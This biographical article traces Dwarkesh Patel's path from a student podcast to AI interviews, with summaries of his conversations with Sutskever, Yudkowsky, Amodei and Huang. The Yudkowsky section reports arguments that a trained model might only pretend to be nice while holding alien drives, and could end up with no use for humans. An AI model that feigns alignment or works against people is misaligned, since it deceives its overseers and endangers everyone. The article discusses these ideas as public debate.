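# Dwarkesh Patel: from computer science student in Austin to AI podcaster

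## The student podcast and the essay that found an audience, 2020–2022

Dwarkesh Patel (born 2000) is an Indian-born podcaster and essayist who works in the United States. He hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a long-form interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history, whose guests have included the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he defended the forecast that AI will take over the research that produces better AI, and that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, will follow by 2030. His career began with a student podcast that hardly covered AI, and he had no doctorate in machine learning or post in technology policy.

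Patel moved to the United States at about nine, and the family lived in North Dakota, West Virginia, Maryland and Texas as his father, a doctor, took new posts. According to Mercury's *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), he graduated in computer science in December 2021 from the University of Texas at Austin, where the teachers included Scott Aaronson, a well-known theorist of quantum computing. Some later accounts wrongly call him a dropout. Others say he worked at the payments company Stripe, but the Mercury profile mentions Stripe only because Patel had interviewed its co-founder Patrick Collison. Patel recalls reaching graduation without having applied for jobs and with no idea what to do next.

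### The email to Bryan Caplan

In the spring of 2020 Patel was a bored sophomore taking classes online. He wrote without an introduction to Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University in Virginia, saying that three of Caplan's books had changed his mind about immigration, education and how many children to have. Caplan wrote back encouragingly, and after some more friendly correspondence Patel asked for a podcast interview. This account comes from Benjamin Wallace's April 2026 profile in the New York Times, and Caplan reprints the passage without correction in *My Dwarkesh Story*.

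Patel's account, unlike Wallace's, mentions that there was no podcast yet. "He assumed I had an actual podcast," Patel told Mercury, adding that it didn't even have a name. He named it *The Lunar Society*, after an 18th-century club of scientists and industrialists in Birmingham, England, and later renamed it after himself. The Caplan episode is dated 22 May 2020 in the show's original feed, so accounts that put the email in 2021 are at least seven months late.

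Dwarkesh Podcast's *Bryan Caplan* page lists the subjects of the hour-long episode: open borders, universal basic income, appeasement, China, the education system, two books Caplan was then writing on poverty and housing regulation, and the "idea trap", Caplan's argument that poor growth breeds bad economic ideas, which keep growth poor. Together they cover most of what Caplan had published. Patel had spent a week reading for the interview. Caplan noticed, and told Wallace that Patel "had his own close-reading questions", while other interviewers repeated one another's.

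By luck, Caplan and his sons spent a couple of months that summer in Austin, at the house of Steve Kuhn, a former hedge fund manager who later founded a professional pickleball league. Patel had lunch with Caplan nearly every day and came to the house for pickleball, discussion evenings and role-playing games. Kuhn offered to invest in the podcast in return for equity, though it had only a handful of episodes. Patel also designed the trial version of Caplan's blog, Bet On It.

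Caplan thinks Patel would probably have done as well without the help, but acknowledges that he may have been "the marginal factor". Judging by Patel's next few guests, the help seems to have made some difference.

### Cowen, Crawford and the early guests

Caplan liked the interview enough to recommend Patel to Tyler Cowen, a George Mason colleague who co-writes the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen appeared as the fourth guest on 10 July 2020, seven weeks after the first episode.

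The transcript of Patel's episode with Tyler Cowen gives a good idea of how he interviewed at nineteen. In *The Complacent Class* (2017), Cowen had predicted a "great reset", a crisis that the United States would lack the flexibility to handle. Patel asked if the pandemic was it. Cowen thought so, though he had expected it to be five to ten years away. He cited the country's failure to adopt masks or set up serious testing and tracing.

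Patel twice set one of Cowen's books against another. *Stubborn Attachments* argues for economic growth because its returns are enormous when it continues over the long term, whereas *The Complacent Class* treats history as cyclical. Patel asked whether the case for growth would be much weaker if growth keeps breaking down. Cowen replied that it depends on the time horizon. There will be slow periods, like the one that probably began in 1973, but with reasonably liberal institutions growth can still advance over centuries. Patel later said that Cowen's *Big Business* reads like a love letter to the complacent, and asked why fewer startups should worry anyone if the existing giants are so good. Cowen said that most of the fall in startups had turned out to be in retail, which he didn't think he had known when he wrote *The Complacent Class*, and that he was now less pessimistic about it.

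Patel asked about a lecture Cowen had given at Stanford, but Cowen remembered almost nothing of it except guessing, half in jest, that humanity had another 700 or 800 years. Patel challenged that guess with an argument he had heard from the physicist David Deutsch, that free societies innovate faster than closed ones and so should find defences before their enemies find ways to destroy them. Cowen answered that destroying is much easier than building, and that he worried less about a totalitarian rival than about a wacky general or a false alarm over incoming missiles.

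The exchange about college is closest to Patel's own situation. He asked what a student gets for tens of thousands of dollars a year that free economics videos can't supply. Cowen answered that students get mentors, contact with different kinds of people and some sense of how hierarchies work, and said he would replace only the worst fifth of a degree with online material. Patel replied that the interview itself was a kind of substitute ("I get the privilege of Tyler Cowen without going to George Mason"), which fairly describes the podcast's purpose at that stage.

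Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and industry, was the sixth guest, on 25 August. *The Lunar Society with Dwarkesh Patel*, a page on Crawford's site The Roots of Progress, introduces the host simply as a computer science student at UT Austin and lists three topics: the great stagnation, the thesis that technological and economic progress has slowed since the early 1970s; the linear model of innovation, in which basic science leads to applied research and then to products; and the difference between expecting the future to go well and resolving to make it go well. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jason Crawford* page summarizes the episode as technological history plus "the philosophy of progress", a phrase around which a small online movement was forming at the time.

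The other guests reflected the same interests. Four of the first nine were George Mason economists: Caplan, Cowen, Robin Hanson and Alex Tabarrok. Caleb Watney talked about American innovation policy, Charles Murray about the history of human accomplishment, Scott Young about teaching oneself hard subjects, and Aaronson about quantum computing. Michael Huemer and David Friedman, both free-market anarchists, came on in 2021. Patel's episode notes mention AI only briefly, in half a segment with Watney and in the programmer Robert Martin's thoughts on automating programming. The most common theme is advice for people Patel's age, which twelve of the first eighteen sets of notes mention, often as "advice to 20 yr old".

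The podcast was a side project with an irregular schedule. Patel released thirteen episodes between May and November 2020, none for the next six months, and five more by October 2021. The guests from George Mason seem to have attracted listeners. One listener wrote years later on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about finding the show while searching for interviews with Cowen and Caplan, then staying for unfamiliar guests.

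### Small grants

The first money came from Anil Varanasi, co-founder of the network-infrastructure company Meter and a former student of Caplan's. Varanasi asked how much Patel would need to continue full time for six months, and sent him the $10,000 he named. Patel thought the figure was high, since he was living with his parents in Texas and spent almost nothing.

The sources disagree about when Varanasi offered the money. Wallace says Patel had only a couple of blog posts and the one episode with Caplan at the time, which would mean the early summer of 2020. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* quotes this account. In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast written around the middle of 2024, Patel puts the offer at about the time of his graduation, when the show had a few hundred listeners, and says that the essay Jeff Bezos praised came "a couple months later". The essay dates from April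 2022, so Patel's order of events fits the other dates, and the money most likely arrived around the turn of 2022. If so, Varanasi was backing someone who still had very few listeners but had been podcasting for a year and a half and had released at least eighteen episodes.

A month after that, an organisation called Effective Ideas added another small grant. Patel then won an award from Emergent Ventures, the grant programme that Cowen runs at George Mason's Mercatus Center. The Center launched it in 2018 to back "high-risk, high-reward ideas", according to the EA Forum's *Emergent Ventures* entry. The Chronicle of Philanthropy names the investor Peter Thiel as its primary backer and lists access to Cowen's Silicon Valley contacts among its benefits. Cowen announced Patel's award in April 2022. Patel's entry, one of fourteen in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 19th cohort*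 (2022), reads: "Dwarkesh Patel, Austin, podcasting and general career support."

None of these grants seems to have required anything specific of Patel. Cowen had by then known Patel's interviewing at first hand for almost two years, so the award was less speculative than the programme's description suggests. In their second interview, about *Talent*, a book on spotting gifted people, Patel asked Cowen how he chooses, describing imaginary applicants and asking for a verdict on each. Cowen was immediately suspicious of a very humble applicant and considered a twenty-year-old in a crisp, clean shirt too conformist. Patel also asked whether reading the book would help someone win an Emergent Ventures grant.

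### "The mystery of the miracle year"

Patel had kept a blog alongside the podcast, and in the spring of 2022 he moved it to Substack, a newsletter and podcast platform, after consulting the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel. In *Blogger drama. Lots of blogger drama*, Hoel (2022) recalls that he was very supportive and wanted every blogger to move because each one would strengthen Substack's network and add to its legitimacy. Caplan had just made the same move and reported four times as many subscribers within two weeks.

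"The mystery of the miracle year" is dated 14 April 2022 in Patel's Substack archive. The notes to the Murray episode of October 2020 already list "miracle years" as a topic. In the essay, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel asks why many great scientists made several apparently separate breakthroughs within a year or two. Einstein did so in 1905, while working as a patent clerk. Newton worked on gravity and calculus in 1665–66, when plague had closed Cambridge. Patel also cites Darwin, Gauss and von Neumann, and, outside science, Linus Torvalds, who wrote the first version of Linux at about 21.

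Patel rejects the explanation that, among hundreds of great scientists, a few will have an unusually productive year by chance. He argues that Einstein, Newton and Darwin are not a random draw, so a pattern among them would matter even if nobody else showed it. He also cites a 2020 study by Yair and Goldstein, who found that eminent scientists and economists were roughly three to four times as productive in their best year as in a typical year.

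That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because anyone's best year beats their average one. If a scientist averages one notable paper a year, scattered by chance over a thirty-year career, the best year will usually contain three or four. The examples of the giants are also weak evidence, since Patel picked them because they fit. A reply under the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, apparently from Patel, restates the claim more modestly, saying that not all scientific careers go this way, but that bunching happens more often than it would by chance and that many of the most important discoveries came from it. This may well be true, but showing it would take a comparison with what chance produces, which the essay doesn't attempt.

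Patel offers several compatible explanations for the pattern, if it is real. A scientist who reaches the right problem at the right time can make the easy discoveries before competitors catch up, and each result helps produce the next, as calculus did for gravity. Age could matter too. Quick reasoning declines after the twenties while knowledge keeps accumulating, so the combination may peak early, at an age when people are often free of duties. Einstein had an undemanding job, and Darwin had just returned from the *Beagle* voyage with family money and no plan.

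Patel spends longest on the explanation that success brings obligations. Von Neumann published nearly one major paper a month between 1927 and 1929. He then emigrated, had a family, did war work on ballistics and nuclear weapons, and advised the government on defence. Patel doesn't fault any one of these, but calls it tragic that together they took decades from the greatest genius known to history. He guesses that exceptions to the decline, such as Marie Curie and Frederick Sanger, avoided such duties, but admits he doesn't know enough about them to say.

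A reader's comment under the essay proposes a good test. If obligations were the main cause of the decline, removing them should restore productivity, and sabbaticals and retirement should produce bursts of great work. The commenter hadn't seen this in academic life and suspected that declining ability was the reason. Another reader mentioned Euler, who was enormously productive late in life and while blind. Neither point refutes the essay, but both suggest that freedom matters less than it implies, and its practical conclusion depends on freedom. Patel ends by urging that smart people in their twenties be given time to explore far-fetched ideas without menial work or arbitrary deadlines, which is close to what Varanasi's $10,000 had just paid for in his own case. He remarks that a modern PhD programme is the opposite.

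The essay spread fast. Two days after the archive date, Rickard (2022), in *Annus Mirabilis*, already described it as a post that had "been floating around". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, then praised it on Twitter and followed Patel, only the 42nd account he had chosen to follow. Hoel reports that this confused Patel, and that Patel's following grew roughly tenfold. Patel told Mercury he remembered Bezos calling him thoughtful and thought-provoking and telling him to keep going. Patel's parents, who considered the podcast a distraction, wondered whether Bezos might have a job for him at Amazon.

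The liveliest objection came from the blogger behind Secretum Secretorum, a former guest on the show, who admitted to being jealous but thought the essay was good. The blogger argued that scientists now have far more to learn before they reach the frontier, so they spend their twenties absorbing what earlier people discovered in theirs. Einstein was the most recent scientific example the blogger could find in the essay. (Von Neumann's run in the late 1920s came later, but it is still old enough to support the argument.) The blogger also doubted that free time would produce much science, expecting bright young people with money and no duties to found apps and write posts about innovation in the hope of winning grants like Emergent Ventures or a billionaire's attention. The blogger predicted that Patel would never have a miracle year and would keep blogging and podcasting instead.

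This has some force as a criticism of the essay's remedy, because the historical cases show that some discoverers had leisure, but not that paying for leisure produces discoveries. It was half right as a prediction about Patel, since the podcasting continued, though for a long time Patel didn't intend it to.

### Two months from quitting

By Patel's account in the Dwarkesh Podcast update, the attention from Bezos delayed his decision to quit by a couple of months, but it did not make podcasting look like a career. For at least another year he still planned to wind the show down and start a company. He moved to San Francisco and began building demos of "GPT wrappers", simple products built on OpenAI's language models. The show was still small. In the notes to the second Cowen interview, he asked listeners to share the episode because it would help "a small podcast like mine".

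Varanasi had doubts too. About a year before the update, he told Patel half-jokingly that the $10,000 was one of his biggest regrets, because it had let Patel waste his talents on a tiny podcast instead of moving on to something more ambitious. Varanasi has since changed his mind. "I was 2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years," Patel wrote. He says he kept going mostly because he always had an interview coming up with someone he was excited to talk to, and he planned to quit after that one.

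## The turn to AI interviews, 2023–2024

Few of Patel's guests in 2022 worked on AI. In the first seven months they included a historian of the Napoleonic Wars, a biographer of John von Neumann, a geneticist and a co-founder of a prediction market. Patel also flew to the Bahamas to interview Sam Bankman-Fried, a few months before Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed. Later that year he interviewed experts on embryo selection, construction, the Americas before Columbus and the New York planner Robert Moses. Two of the year's 25 episodes have AI in their titles. One is with David Deutsch, and its notes link to a post in which Patel argues against Deutsch's view of AI. The other is with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and also covers utopia and infinite ethics.

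On 3 January 2023, five weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Patel released an interview with Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. They discussed whether this is the most important century in history, and whether Karnofsky regretted giving OpenAI $30 million in 2016.

Three terms recur in the AI episodes. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Scaling means improving AI models by training them with more computing power and data. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

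### Counting the episodes

These totals come from Patel's feed and MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Dwarkesh Podcast*, a catalogue that includes the last two episodes of 2023. The last row is a judgement based on the episode descriptions.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 25 | 20 |
| AI or a related theme in the title | 2 | 11 |
| Mainly about AI | 0 | 8 |

The eight interviews are with Karnofsky, Ilya Sutskever, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, plus two with the researcher Carl Shulman. They make up a little under half of the show's running time in 2023, so by a strict count it wasn't yet mainly about AI that year.

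Patel also discussed AI in episodes on other subjects. He asked Richard Rhodes, the historian of the atomic bomb, how AI progress resembles the Manhattan Project. His interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, begins with a discussion of whether winning maths competitions requires AGI. The interview with Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, includes a segment on Bismarck's career as an example of misalignment. Patel still ended the year with interviews with Andrew Roberts about Churchill and Jung Chang about Mao.

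### Sutskever and the limits of imitation

Patel interviewed Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, at the company's offices and released the 48-minute episode on 27 March 2023. They mainly discussed how far away AGI was and whether the current way of building models would lead to it.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. Patel suggested that such training might let a model match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that a good enough model could be asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from ordinary people's data, because predicting their words very well requires understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produced them. Such a model, he said, could then work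 out how someone with a different mix of qualities would behave.

This explains how a model could recombine human abilities, but it doesn't show that the combinations would go far beyond the best people. Sutskever claimed only that extrapolation works "to a pretty decent degree". Patel didn't press him, but soon returned to the same doubt by asking whether a model could improve without humans, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had by playing against itself. Sutskever said yes, though he would prefer human teachers to keep doing about 1% of the work.

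Some of Sutskever's other answers had little substance. He called so many research directions promising that Patel remarked, "Everything is promising." When Patel asked what share of GDP AI would produce by 2030, Sutskever wouldn't give even a rough number. He gave a fuller answer when Patel asked him to suppose that the share turned out small and to explain why. Sutskever named reliability, because the models would be worth much less if people still had to check every answer.

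The episode had more than half a million views on YouTube by February 2024, and according to Mercury it won Patel's parents over to the podcast. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, founded the company Safe Superintelligence and returned to the show on 25 November 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with a new age of research to follow. He had partly anticipated this view in 2023, when he told Patel that the existing approach would go very far but probably wouldn't be the final form of AGI.

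### Four hours with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had spent about two decades thinking about the dangers of AI, and he expected it to kill everyone. Patel recorded their interview the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium on further AI training runs, and released it on 6 April 2023. By Patel's summary, he spent the four hours trying to think of reasons AI might not kill us all, while Yudkowsky explained why Patel was wrong.

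They started with the moratorium. Patel worried that calling for one before the models were dangerous would look like crying wolf, and thought it might be wiser to save public support until a GPT-6 arrived. Yudkowsky agreed that the existing models weren't dangerous, but said that nobody could predict what the next ones would do, and that AI might by then be too entrenched to stop. He didn't expect a few years' pause to solve alignment, but he had a faint hope of using the time to make humans more intelligent.

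Much of Patel's case for optimism was that language models learn from human writing. He argued that to produce such writing, a model has to simulate the thoughts and emotions behind it, so it should start with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays a character doesn't turn into that character. Patel compared the model instead to a child who is told to be nice, and who will probably become nice rather than keep up an act for twenty years. Yudkowsky offered his own childhood as a counterexample, saying that his parents raised him as an Orthodox Jew and he learned to pretend. When Patel pointed out that most people don't leave their religion, Yudkowsky said that the religions we know are the ones that were good at keeping people, and that a religion introduced by aliens would lose many more.

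Patel then argued that training tends to favour simpler solutions, and that a system that is nice is simpler than one with something else inside that pretends to be. Yudkowsky answered that training rewards predicting everybody on the internet and switching between them as the text changes, rather than being any one person. This is a good reply, because the simplest system for imitating everyone may not resemble a person at all.

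Patel won one concession from Yudkowsky, who accepted that learning from human text makes alignment more likely than evolving an AI in a ruthless simulation would, perhaps ten times more likely. But Yudkowsky thought the chance was still almost zero.

Patel made his best point when he questioned Yudkowsky's confidence. He admitted that he didn't know what was going on inside the models, but said that Yudkowsky didn't either, and that being wary is different from having no hope. He suggested, as one possibility among many, that an AI driven to predict humans might keep them around for the data. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have no need to predict people who no longer existed, and that each extra detail in such a story makes it less probable.

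The same rule applies to Yudkowsky's story, which also has several steps: training produces a jumble of strange drives, the drives become coherent as the model gets smarter, and the resulting system has no use for people. He defends it by arguing that most goals would be best served by a universe without humans, so extinction needs fewer special assumptions than survival. That argument depends on how much training on human text makes a model's goals resemble human ones, which was their original disagreement.

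Patel wasn't persuaded. His notes direct listeners to an hour late in the conversation where the two debate the main reasons he "still" thought doom unlikely. In June he released two episodes with Shulman, who explained how AI might take over AI research and cause an intelligence explosion, and why he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Patel wrote that no part of his worldview was the same afterwards. Christiano came on in October and explained where he disagreed with Shulman. His timelines, 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, were longer than those of Legg, who had told Patel five days earlier that he expected AGI around 2028.

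### Amodei on why scaling works

Patel opened *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a two-hour interview released on 8 August 2023, with its central question of why a model becomes intelligent when it gets enough computing power and varied data. Amodei, one of the earliest believers in scaling, said nobody really knows. Larger models get better at predicting the next word, and the average improvement is very regular, but particular abilities, such as arithmetic, are much harder to forecast. He compared this to the weather, where averages are predictable but a given day isn't.

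Patel again asked his guest to suppose that he was wrong, and to explain why scaling might stop working before models reached human level. Amodei thought a shortage of data or computing power was possible but unlikely. If bigger models stopped improving even with enough of both, he would suspect that next-word prediction was the problem. In advanced programming, a few rare tokens matter far more than the rest, and a model trained to predict every token might not learn those few well.

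Patel asked Amodei why the models, which he said had memorised almost all human knowledge, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that a treatment for one condition should work for another. Amodei replied that the models already showed ordinary creativity but weren't yet skilled enough for big discoveries. He conceded that their knowledge ought to give them some advantage already, and said, "I don't really have an answer to that." He expected the first discoveries to be in biology, because it depends more on knowing many facts than physics does.

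Amodei had co-written OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Patel also told him that this fear now looked laughable, and asked why anyone should believe his new warning that models might help terrorists carry out biological attacks within two or three years. Amodei said that the GPT-2 post had been an experiment in being careful under uncertainty, and that there was now far more evidence. He still wouldn't call the new danger certain, and said the odds could be fifty-fifty.

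Amodei also predicted that in two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel asked why such a model couldn't replace workers, a question he later took up in his essays. Amodei mentioned the difficulty of fitting AI into companies, and warned that AI might become able to do most AI research before or after it could hold such a conversation.

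When Patel interviewed Amodei again in 2026, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* recounts that he also said AGI hadn't arrived. These statements are compatible because his forecast was about AI passing for an educated person in conversation, which is a lower bar than AGI.

Mercury reported that the 2023 episode is part of the congressional record, but this is unconfirmed. Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, two weeks before the episode came out. The official record of that hearing, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, lists a Wall Street Journal article as the only submission and doesn't mention the podcast. The episode may still appear elsewhere in the congressional record.

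### Why AI

Patel explained his turn to AI afterwards, in 2024. He told Mercury that AI could be "the most important thing ever", and that because creating it is like creating a new society, everything that helps to explain society is relevant to it. He told TIME that AI was the most multidisciplinary and intellectually stimulating topic around. This explains why he kept inviting historians and economists, whom he could ask about power, war or growth as part of his work on AI.

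The other reason he gave Mercury was more personal. He said that ambitious young people meet those who are supposed to be in charge and find ordinary, competent people who don't always have the problem under control. Some of his guests had thought less about their subject than he had hoped, and on a few narrow topics he felt he had thought more than they had. He concluded that he was now one of the people supposed to do the thinking.

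### The end of The Lunar Society

Patel later said he dropped the podcast's original name because people kept mistaking it for a crypto show. Crypto enthusiasts say "to the moon" when they expect a price to soar. The episodes with Bankman-Fried and other crypto guests probably added to the confusion.

Members of the original Birmingham club, including the engineer James Watt, the chemist Joseph Priestley and the potter Josiah Wedgwood, discussed subjects from steam engines to the abolition of slavery as the Industrial Revolution was taking shape. The old name suited Patel's podcast better once it turned to AI than it had when he was a student, because he thinks people will look back on the present in a similar way and wants the important debates about it to have happened on his show.

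The name change is hard to date exactly because podcast directories now put the new name on every old episode. Infinite Loops (2023), another podcast, introduced Patel as the host of The Lunar Society in February 2023. He welcomed Sutskever to The Lunar Society in March, and Yudkowsky in the episode released in April. On 12 July a coffee sponsor's discount link still ended in "lunar", though the sponsor might have kept an old link. In August he thanked Amodei only for coming on "the podcast". The change therefore seems most likely to have happened in the second half of 2023, but the only firm limits are early April 2023 and TIME's use of the new name in 2024.

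### Recognition in 2024

In March 2024 the New Yorker published *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, an article by Andrew Marantz about people who fear AI. Marantz wrote that the podcast was to "the doomer crowd", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, what Joe Rogan's show is to jujitsu enthusiasts. The comparison describes the audience, not Patel's own opinion, since Patel had spent four hours arguing with the most famous doomer.

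Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came on the show in April. In September TIME put Patel on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI, named Zuckerberg among his admirers, and called the podcast vital listening for people who work on AI. TIME also noted that some critics find podcasts like Patel's too friendly to technology leaders, who can ramble without the challenges a newspaper reporter might make. The criticism fits parts of the Sutskever interview, where Patel met several evasive answers with no more than a joke. It fits the Amodei interview less well, since Patel confronted Amodei with the GPT-2 warning and got him to admit that he couldn't explain the missing discoveries.

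## How the podcast is made, paid for and judged

In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from March 2025, Patel said he picks guests by whether he wants to spend one to two weeks reading everything they have written and going through all their interviews. He thinks less about the hour of conversation, because "the research is my life". Influential people often ask to come on, and he says no more often than not.

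Patel says famous guests don't help the show much. His most popular guest by far was Sarah Paine, a historian at the Naval War College whom few people had heard of, and he has suggested that her episodes account for much of the show's viewing time. David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA, came second, followed by Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg. The heads of the AI labs ranked lower.

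### Preparation

Patel prepares mostly by reading, starting with the guest's books and papers, and then talks to the guest's colleagues. Before interviewing Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, he expected to have read most of the lab's papers from the previous couple of years, and he talked to a dozen AI researchers. He told Mercury that he also tries exercises from the papers, and that he programmed a transformer, the network design behind language models, before the Sutskever interview. Most of what he reads never comes up in the interviews. He aims to learn the useful core of an undergraduate course, which he considers much easier than learning to practise in the field, since he only has to ask the questions.

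He makes flash cards as he goes and reviews them at intervals. Patel said that studying a hard subject without them is like being a general who takes a hill, retreats and has to take it again the next day. He regrets the episodes he prepared before he used cards, because he has forgotten most of what he learned.

The other source of questions is his friends. Patel has a group chat with several AI researchers and sees them often. He told two of them, Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, that the podcast's output "just comes from you and a couple other people". He was being generous, but such friends can tell him which of a guest's claims people in the field dispute, information that papers often leave out.

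But two weeks of study doesn't equip Patel to settle disputes between experts. In *Jensen Huang*, a spring 2026 interview with the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, Patel asked how chip production could keep doubling. Huang answered that no bottleneck lasts more than two or three years. When Patel said that other guests had told him the exact opposite and that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge, Huang replied, "The beautiful thing is you're talking to the expert."

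### The Gwern Branwen episode

Gwern Branwen is a pseudonymous essayist who saw early that scaling would work. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recounts meeting Patel at a private conference and agreeing on an interview. Branwen's one condition was that Patel publish only text, because of past attacks on Branwen and family members and the general decline of privacy online.

Patel and Gwern talked in person for several hours in August 2024. They prepared a transcript of more than 15,000 words, moving some questions, cutting padding and adding links. Patel also wanted a video, since hardly any of the podcast's viewers read transcripts. Voice actors, computer graphics and synthetic speech did not work out, so he acted out the interview with a friend, Chris Painter, and replaced Painter on screen with an avatar. Some viewers took Painter's voice for an AI's and complained that it sounded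 robotic. Painter had a T-shirt made saying that he was not Gwern.

Patel told viewers at the start, "This isn't his voice. This isn't his face. But these are his words." The words were his, but the two had edited and reordered them first, so the film shows a smoother conversation than the one in August. Branwen reports that people who mentioned the episode at the time liked it, while clips reposted to Twitter in mid-2026 drew mostly hostile comments.

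The episode ended with an appeal for donations, which Patel had talked Branwen into. The appeal raised a six-figure sum over the next few years and helped Branwen move to the San Francisco area sooner. In August 2025 Patel asked listeners for money again, to fight factory farming, alongside an interview with Lewis Bollard, who leads Open Philanthropy's grant-making on farm animal welfare.

### *The Scaling Era*

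Patel and Gavin Leech turned the interviews into a book, *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025*, which Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company, released digitally in March 2025. They arranged excerpts by topic, so Amodei's comments on why scaling works appear near Hassabis's on DeepMind's plans. Carl Shulman's argument from the growth of primate brains appears near Tyler Cowen's reasons for not expecting explosive economic growth. Margin notes explain terms the speakers didn't. The book also includes a previously unreleased interview with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

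Bricken praised the book's arrangement by topic and the introduction's diagrams of what goes into training a model, and Douglas said his parents would finally understand his job. Both men are quoted in the book and were helping a friend launch it, so their praise is weak evidence of the book's quality. Arranging the extracts by topic makes answers easy to compare, but short extracts tend to leave out the follow-up questions, and in the 2023 interviews guests often had to concede a point when answering those.

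### Staff, sponsors and formats in 2026

Patel first thought of the podcast as a business in 2024, when he was selling advertisements for the Zuckerberg episode and saw that they could pay for a full-time editor. After that interview, his business account was overdrawn by 23 cents. By November 2026 he had editors and a general manager, Max Farrens, who appeared on air with him and helped with the writing. He could also pay for research. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, studied what has improved the first stage of training language models. Patel estimated that the study had used tens of thousands of dollars of computing, perhaps $100,000.

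Finding guests remained the main bottleneck. In the earlier progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel had said he took few chances on unknown people because an interview too poor to release wastes a couple of weeks of preparation, travel and production. More than once, an elderly scholar he had meant to interview "someday" died before he could do so.

His remedy was to pay people who already knew the field. In *Hiring scouts to help me find guests*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast home page dates to 15 January 2026, Patel offered $100 an hour for five to ten hours a week. He wanted roughly one scout each for biology, history, economics, mathematics and physics, and AI and hardware, which would cost $2,500 to $5,000 a week. The scouts would also put together reading lists to help him prepare.

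The post is the clearest statement of what Patel wants in a guest. He looks for deep experts who can connect their subject to many others and are willing to speculate. He thinks academics often hide that ability in their published work, so someone has to have heard them talk. A reader replied that Patel was about to pay for the wrong thing. The reader suggested buying one-page files with clips, claims and draft questions, leaving the searching to AI and only matters of taste to people. This seems sensible, though the files would still depend on recordings of the potential guest talking.

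The post also describes a format Patel hoped to try, in which a mathematician explains one topic at a blackboard and he interrupts whenever he is confused. By May 2026 he had made two blackboard episodes with Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX. The first covers how AI labs train and serve their models, and the second explains how a chip is built up from logic gates. In a similar episode, Eric Jang explained how to build AlphaGo from scratch. The podcast's notes offer flash cards for Jang's episode, and both flash cards and practice problems for Pope's first. Patel also releases narrated essays, such as one about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In 2025 he told Bricken and Douglas that short YouTube clips had accounted for at least half of the podcast's growth.

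Advertising pays for much of this. Sponsors in 2026 included Google, Jane Street (a trading firm), Cursor (a coding tool), Crusoe (a cloud company), Labelbox (which sells tests for AI models) and Grok Bot (an AI assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI). Mercury, a financial technology company whose magazine ran the 2024 profile, was another.

Patel writes many of the advertisements as first-person accounts of his own work, and they give most of the available detail about production. In one, an editor posts a rough cut, Grok Bot matches Patel's notes to the right moments and suggests edits, and Patel reviews the best clips on his phone (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). In another, Grok Bot searches his messages and the credits of documentaries for a new editor (Patel, 2026, notes to *Dylan Patel*). The steps are probably accurate, but the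 enthusiasm for Grok Bot is paid advertising.

### Arguing with Jensen Huang

Patel spent 37 minutes of the Huang interview on whether Nvidia should sell AI chips to China. He said that he didn't know what he thought about the issue and that he liked to argue against his guests. When he interviewed Amodei, who supports export controls, he had argued against them.

Patel began with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding because it was so good at finding security holes, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. He asked whether it would threaten the United States if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, which China already had, and that China also had cheap energy and half of the world's AI researchers. He thought the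 safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk and agree on what not to use AI for.

Patel replied that China would eventually build a model like Mythos, but that an American lead would give companies time to repair their software first. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of America's computing power, because export controls deny it the most advanced chipmaking machines. He added that computing power would still matter once China had such a model, since a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

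Huang said China could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because it has spare electricity, and that clever algorithms matter more than hardware. Some of his own figures weaken this argument. He said America had a hundred times the computing power of any other country, a far wider gap than the one Patel gave. He also compared China's chips to Hopper, an older Nvidia generation, and called the newer Blackwell fifty times better. If these figures are right, China would need an enormous number of extra chips to keep up.

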